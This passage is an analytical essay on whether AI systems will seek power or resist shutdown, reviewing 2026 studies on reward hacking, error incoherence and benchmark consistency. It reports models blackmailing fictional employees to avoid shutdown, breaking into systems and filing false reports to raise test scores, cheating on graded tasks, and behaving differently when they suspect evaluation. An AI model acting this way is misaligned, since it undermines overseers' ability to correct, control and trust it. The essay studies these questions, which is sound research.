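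Selection explains why a trait spreads among the tasks in training, but not where else it will appear. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became malicious in unrelated conversations. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found a much more contained effect in August 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. They trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks, but was no worse than the ordinary version when nothing involved cheating or grading. For example, it would still refuse to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, it could be talked into things it otherwise refused.

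Good traits can spread as well. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training in honesty, fairness, corrigibility (accepting correction) and similar traits to the usual process. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating. It also became harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful further training.

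That last effect looks a little like goal preservation, since the model's traits now resist change. But the model remained easy to steer in helpful ways, and the resistance could be a by-product of training rather than something the model does to protect its goals. An instrumental tendency might also help developers here, because they chose the traits that persist.

These experiments count against the idea that capability alone determines how strong a tendency will be. Further training can spread cheating or honesty, depending on what it rewards. In the earlier calculation with 99 ways of staying on, the odds of shutdown depended heavily on how training distributes goals, and in these experiments researchers changed that distribution on purpose.

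### Whether errors become more random

Most predictions based on perfect agents assume that a capable system's remaining mistakes will be small departures from the consistent pursuit of a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking a system the same question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. They divided its error into a systematic part, which stays the same across attempts, and a random part, which varies. The error is systematic if a model always picks the same wrong option, and partly random if it switches between options. They call the random share of the total error "error-incoherence".

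The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The random share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more random, although about as accurate.

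Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the random share of error was smaller in larger models on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced this share for most of the models.

The random share of a model's error can rise even as the amount of random error falls. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, half of it random, and a larger one has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is random. The random share rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but the amount of random error falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The larger model would therefore be more reliable at carrying out a plan.

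Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Bigger networks got closer to that point, and the systematic part of their error shrank faster than the random part. If that continued, the random share of the error would approach 100 per cent. But a perfect optimiser has no error, so its random share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Norton's infinite colony of bacteria failed in the same way. We therefore can't find the share that improving systems tend towards by examining a perfect one.

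Hägele and colleagues think this makes the pursuit of a misaligned goal less likely, and expect failures that look more like industrial accidents. In one of their examples, Sonnet 4 gives a different answer almost every time it is asked about being disconnected, which doesn't suggest a settled preference for staying on. But their main measurements use tasks where the right answer is clear and where they think training aimed at the right objective. They acknowledge that a badly specified objective would become the main source of error as systems improve.

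The arithmetic supports that warning. If a wrong objective contributes a systematic error of 0.05 that never shrinks, and random error adds 0.08, random error makes up 62 per cent of the total. If better training then cuts random error to 0.008, its share falls to 14 per cent. The late o3 checkpoint may be an example, because its choices became more consistent as it learned to follow the grader instead of the developers.

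Random errors are also easier to correct in some settings than others. Averaging several answers to a science question reduced the random part of the error in proportion to the number of answers, for up to 32 answers. An agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because it can't average repeated attempts at an irreversible action.

### What a high average hides

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in the best current models. They wrote 544 questions that most people would find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the groups from questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, so the exam targets known weaknesses.

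Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the questions. Nearly three quarters of all wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text.

Very different systems can have the same average accuracy of 97 per cent. One might always fail on the same 3 per cent of questions, while another might have a 3 per cent chance of failing on any question each time it is asked. If we ask each question four times, the first system gets all four answers right for 97 per cent of questions, and the second for only about 89 per cent.

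An agent that accepts shutdown in 97 per cent of tests might refuse at random, or it might always refuse in a particular 3 per cent of situations. If its refusals are random, operators can ask again, provided the agent hasn't done anything irreversible in the meantime. If it always refuses in the same situations, asking again won't help, and the risk depends on which situations those are. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither would ε-optimality, which also concerns an average.

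These results also make it harder to think of capability as a single error that shrinks towards zero. As Kelly and colleagues point out, models that fail on easy questions have also contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. Anyone making an argument about shutdown has to specify which abilities a system would need to resist it, because a system might be superhuman at some of them and unreliable at others.

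### Whether current models are evidence about power

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes the messiness of current systems as a reason to doubt the traditional argument. According to that argument, developers train a system on many tasks, power helps with most of them, and the system therefore learns to seek power generally. Amodei calls this a "vague conceptual argument" that people mistake for a proof. He thinks it assumes that AI systems pursue one narrow goal consistently, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models inherit many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from.

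Amodei thinks AI could be dangerous. He describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude that it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Models from other companies often did the same. He expects some of AI systems' strange behaviours to be persistent and destructive, and thinks the systems become more coherent over long tasks as they become more capable. He also accepts that a model might seek power because it has picked up a power-hungry personality from fiction.

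The blackmail experiment shows that systems far from perfect can resist shutdown, but it is less informative about why they do. A model might write the same threatening message because it reasons that it can't finish its task if it is off, or because it is imitating a desperate machine in a story. Comparing different companies' models also can't show that the tendency rises with capability, because those models aren't a sequence of increasing capability.

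Other reports from 2026 favour Amodei's description of current systems. In recent months, models have broken into a company's systems and filed a false tip about a homicide. They did such things to get higher scores on tests, according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* likewise suggests that current models often try to appear successful, and that much of this behaviour is driven by a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training rather than by a coherent misaligned goal.

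One of the critics who answered Amodei in online discussions argued that current systems' lack of strong power-seeking is connected to their lack of real power. The critic claimed that a system that doesn't converge on seeking power in some form won't be powerful enough for what people ultimately want from AI, and that if someone did build a powerful enough system with that restraint, someone else could build a stronger one without it.

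Another reply concerns the claim about a single narrow goal. An agent with many goals may still devote almost everything to one once it has enough resources, if the others matter much less as they are satisfied. Suppose an agent's score is the square root of the number of paperclips plus 100 times the natural logarithm of one more than the number of staples, and each item takes one unit of resources to make.

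| Units of resources | Share the agent spends on paperclips |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99.4% |

Someone who saw the agent only when it had 1,000 units would think it cared mainly about staples. Its goals don't change with scale, but its behaviour at a small scale is a poor guide to its behaviour at a large one. This answers the objection that the argument assumes a single goal, but it still assumes that the system maximises a score, which Amodei doubts.

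A commenter who defended Amodei's position framed the disagreement in terms of how systems think. A programming agent might ask which actions would make it most likely that the software gets written, and notice that seizing more resources is one of them. Or training might have shaped it just to write good code. The second kind of agent could understand the argument for seizing resources without acting on it, because its training never connected that argument to its actions. People often understand arguments without acting on them. The critic replied that it doesn't matter how particular systems work, since planning for consequences is so effective that someone will eventually build systems that do it.

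Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a version of the reply that depends on a change of design. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, an interview with Shapira, he discusses why a later, more brain-like kind of AI could be ruthless although today's models seem friendly. If that happens, today's models belong to a different sequence from the one that leads to the dangerous systems, and their good behaviour is as little evidence about those systems as a capsule is about an ellipsoid.

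### What could count against the critics

It would be unfair to dismiss the critics because their prediction concerns systems that don't exist yet. In the table of trait frequencies, the trait was very rare for half of training and then became dominant. But if someone can explain every harmless system by saying that it isn't powerful enough, no observation before the catastrophe will count against their prediction.

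We can see how much current evidence says by comparing three hypotheses. Power-seeking might rise gradually with capability, appear only at a very high level, or never become strong. Suppose that we find little of it in current systems, and that this had a 20 per cent chance on the first hypothesis, 90 per cent on the second and 95 per cent on the third. If we began by thinking them equally likely, we should now give the gradual rise a probability of about 10 per cent, the late appearance 44 per cent and the third hypothesis 46 per cent. The evidence has counted heavily against a gradual rise and has hardly affected the choice between the other two. (If we regard the blackmail experiments as strong power-seeking, the gradual hypothesis does much better.)

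To tell the remaining hypotheses apart, the critics would have to say what current systems lack. The most natural candidate is planning, which requires an agent to model the world well enough to see that power would help, and to care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be worth having. Researchers can vary both. They could train a series of systems on longer and longer tasks, rewarding only the final outcome. They would then need to check that each system understood that avoiding shutdown would help with its task and knew how to avoid it, before offering it an easy way to do so.

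If resistance stayed rare throughout the series, even in systems that clearly planned for outcomes and understood their options, that would count against the critics, and if it rose as planning improved, against Amodei's doubts. It would also help to vary whether staying on is useful, for instance by telling a system that another copy will finish its task after it is switched off. A system that resists only to get the task finished should then resist less, whereas one that is playing a part from a story might resist as much as before.

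Evidence also bears on the claim that systems without a drive for power can't be very capable. The claim becomes less plausible each time such a system does something that critics had said would require that drive. Progress on problems like Navier–Stokes already counts somewhat against it, although a critic could reply that mathematics needs no control over the outside world. Running a company for years against determined competitors would be a better test, and critics could strengthen their case by naming such tasks in advance.

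All of these tests are harder to interpret if systems can recognise them. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified some of Anthropic's safety evaluations as tests, and that a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it. Højmark and colleagues found models choosing what users wanted because they suspected the test rewarded this. In the calculation with three hypotheses, such behaviour raises the chance of seeing little power-seeking even if the tendency is rising gradually. If that chance were 60 per cent instead of 20, the gradual hypothesis would still have a probability of about 24 per cent.
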